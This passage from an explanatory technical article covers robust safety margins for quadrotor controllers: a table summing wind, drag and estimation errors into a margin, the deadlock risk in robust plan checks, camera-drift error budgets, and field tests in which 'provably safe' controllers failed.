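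That first version assumes a perfect model and exact measurements. Benders adds a robust layer with a margin for disturbances and measurement noise. A software pipeline estimates the limits of these errors from experimental data, does the heavy calculations before the flight and adjusts the margin to avoid unnecessary caution. He validated this version on a simulated quadcopter, which is a weaker test than the first version had, although the guarantee is stronger. Benders leaves three-dimensional environments and outdoor flight with onboard sensors to future work.

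### One margin for every error

A single margin has to cover wind, model error and estimation error. The controller in the first example uses estimates of position and speed, so errors in them act like extra gusts. A position error of 3 cm causes a false correction of 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 m/s². The table adds up the effects for a drone flying at 2 m/s.

| Source of error | Assumed limit | Effect on acceleration | Part of the margin |
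|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts | 0.4 m/s² | 0.40 m/s² | 10 cm |
| Uncertain drag | 0.1 per second | 0.20 m/s² | 5 cm |
| Position estimate | 3 cm | 0.12 m/s² | 3 cm |
| Speed estimate | 5 cm/s | 0.20 m/s² | 5 cm |
| Total | | 0.92 m/s² | 23 cm |

With this margin, the narrowest gap the drone can use grows from 0.70 to 0.96 m. The worst values will rarely occur together, but the guarantee has to cover the case where they do. A controller that reacts twice as fast, with a correction of −16e − 8ė, would reduce the margin to about 9 cm. The 3 cm from the position estimate would remain, because the drone cannot correct an error it does not detect. Having to tilt also limits how fast a real quadrotor can react.

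Agrawal and colleagues warn that simple ways of making the check robust can also cause a deadlock, which traps the drone because no new plan passes. Suppose a drone has stopped as close to a wall as its margin allows, and a gust pushes it 5 cm closer. If the next plan starts from the measured position and needs the full margin again, every candidate fails at the first moment, even one that flies away from the wall. Starting each new plan from the previous planned position avoids this problem, because the margin already covers the 5 cm.

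Some errors have no fixed limit. When a drone estimates its position from camera images, the error gradually grows, so a margin that is sufficient after one minute may be too small after ten. Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues treat this error as a budget, like battery charge. The backup trajectory takes the drone back to a visual landmark, where it must correct its position before the error exceeds the allowed limit.

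Outdoor tests suggest that such assumptions often fail. *“Provably Safe” in the Wild* reports 16 field tests of a quadrotor with an onboard computer, camera-based position estimates and a controller based on control barrier functions. The quadrotor failed to maintain safety in 4 of the tests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 52% for the failure rate. This rate does not apply directly to gatekeeper, because the controller did not use a tube or a backup trajectory. But a tube relies on the same estimates of position and speed, and its proof no longer holds once their errors exceed the margin.
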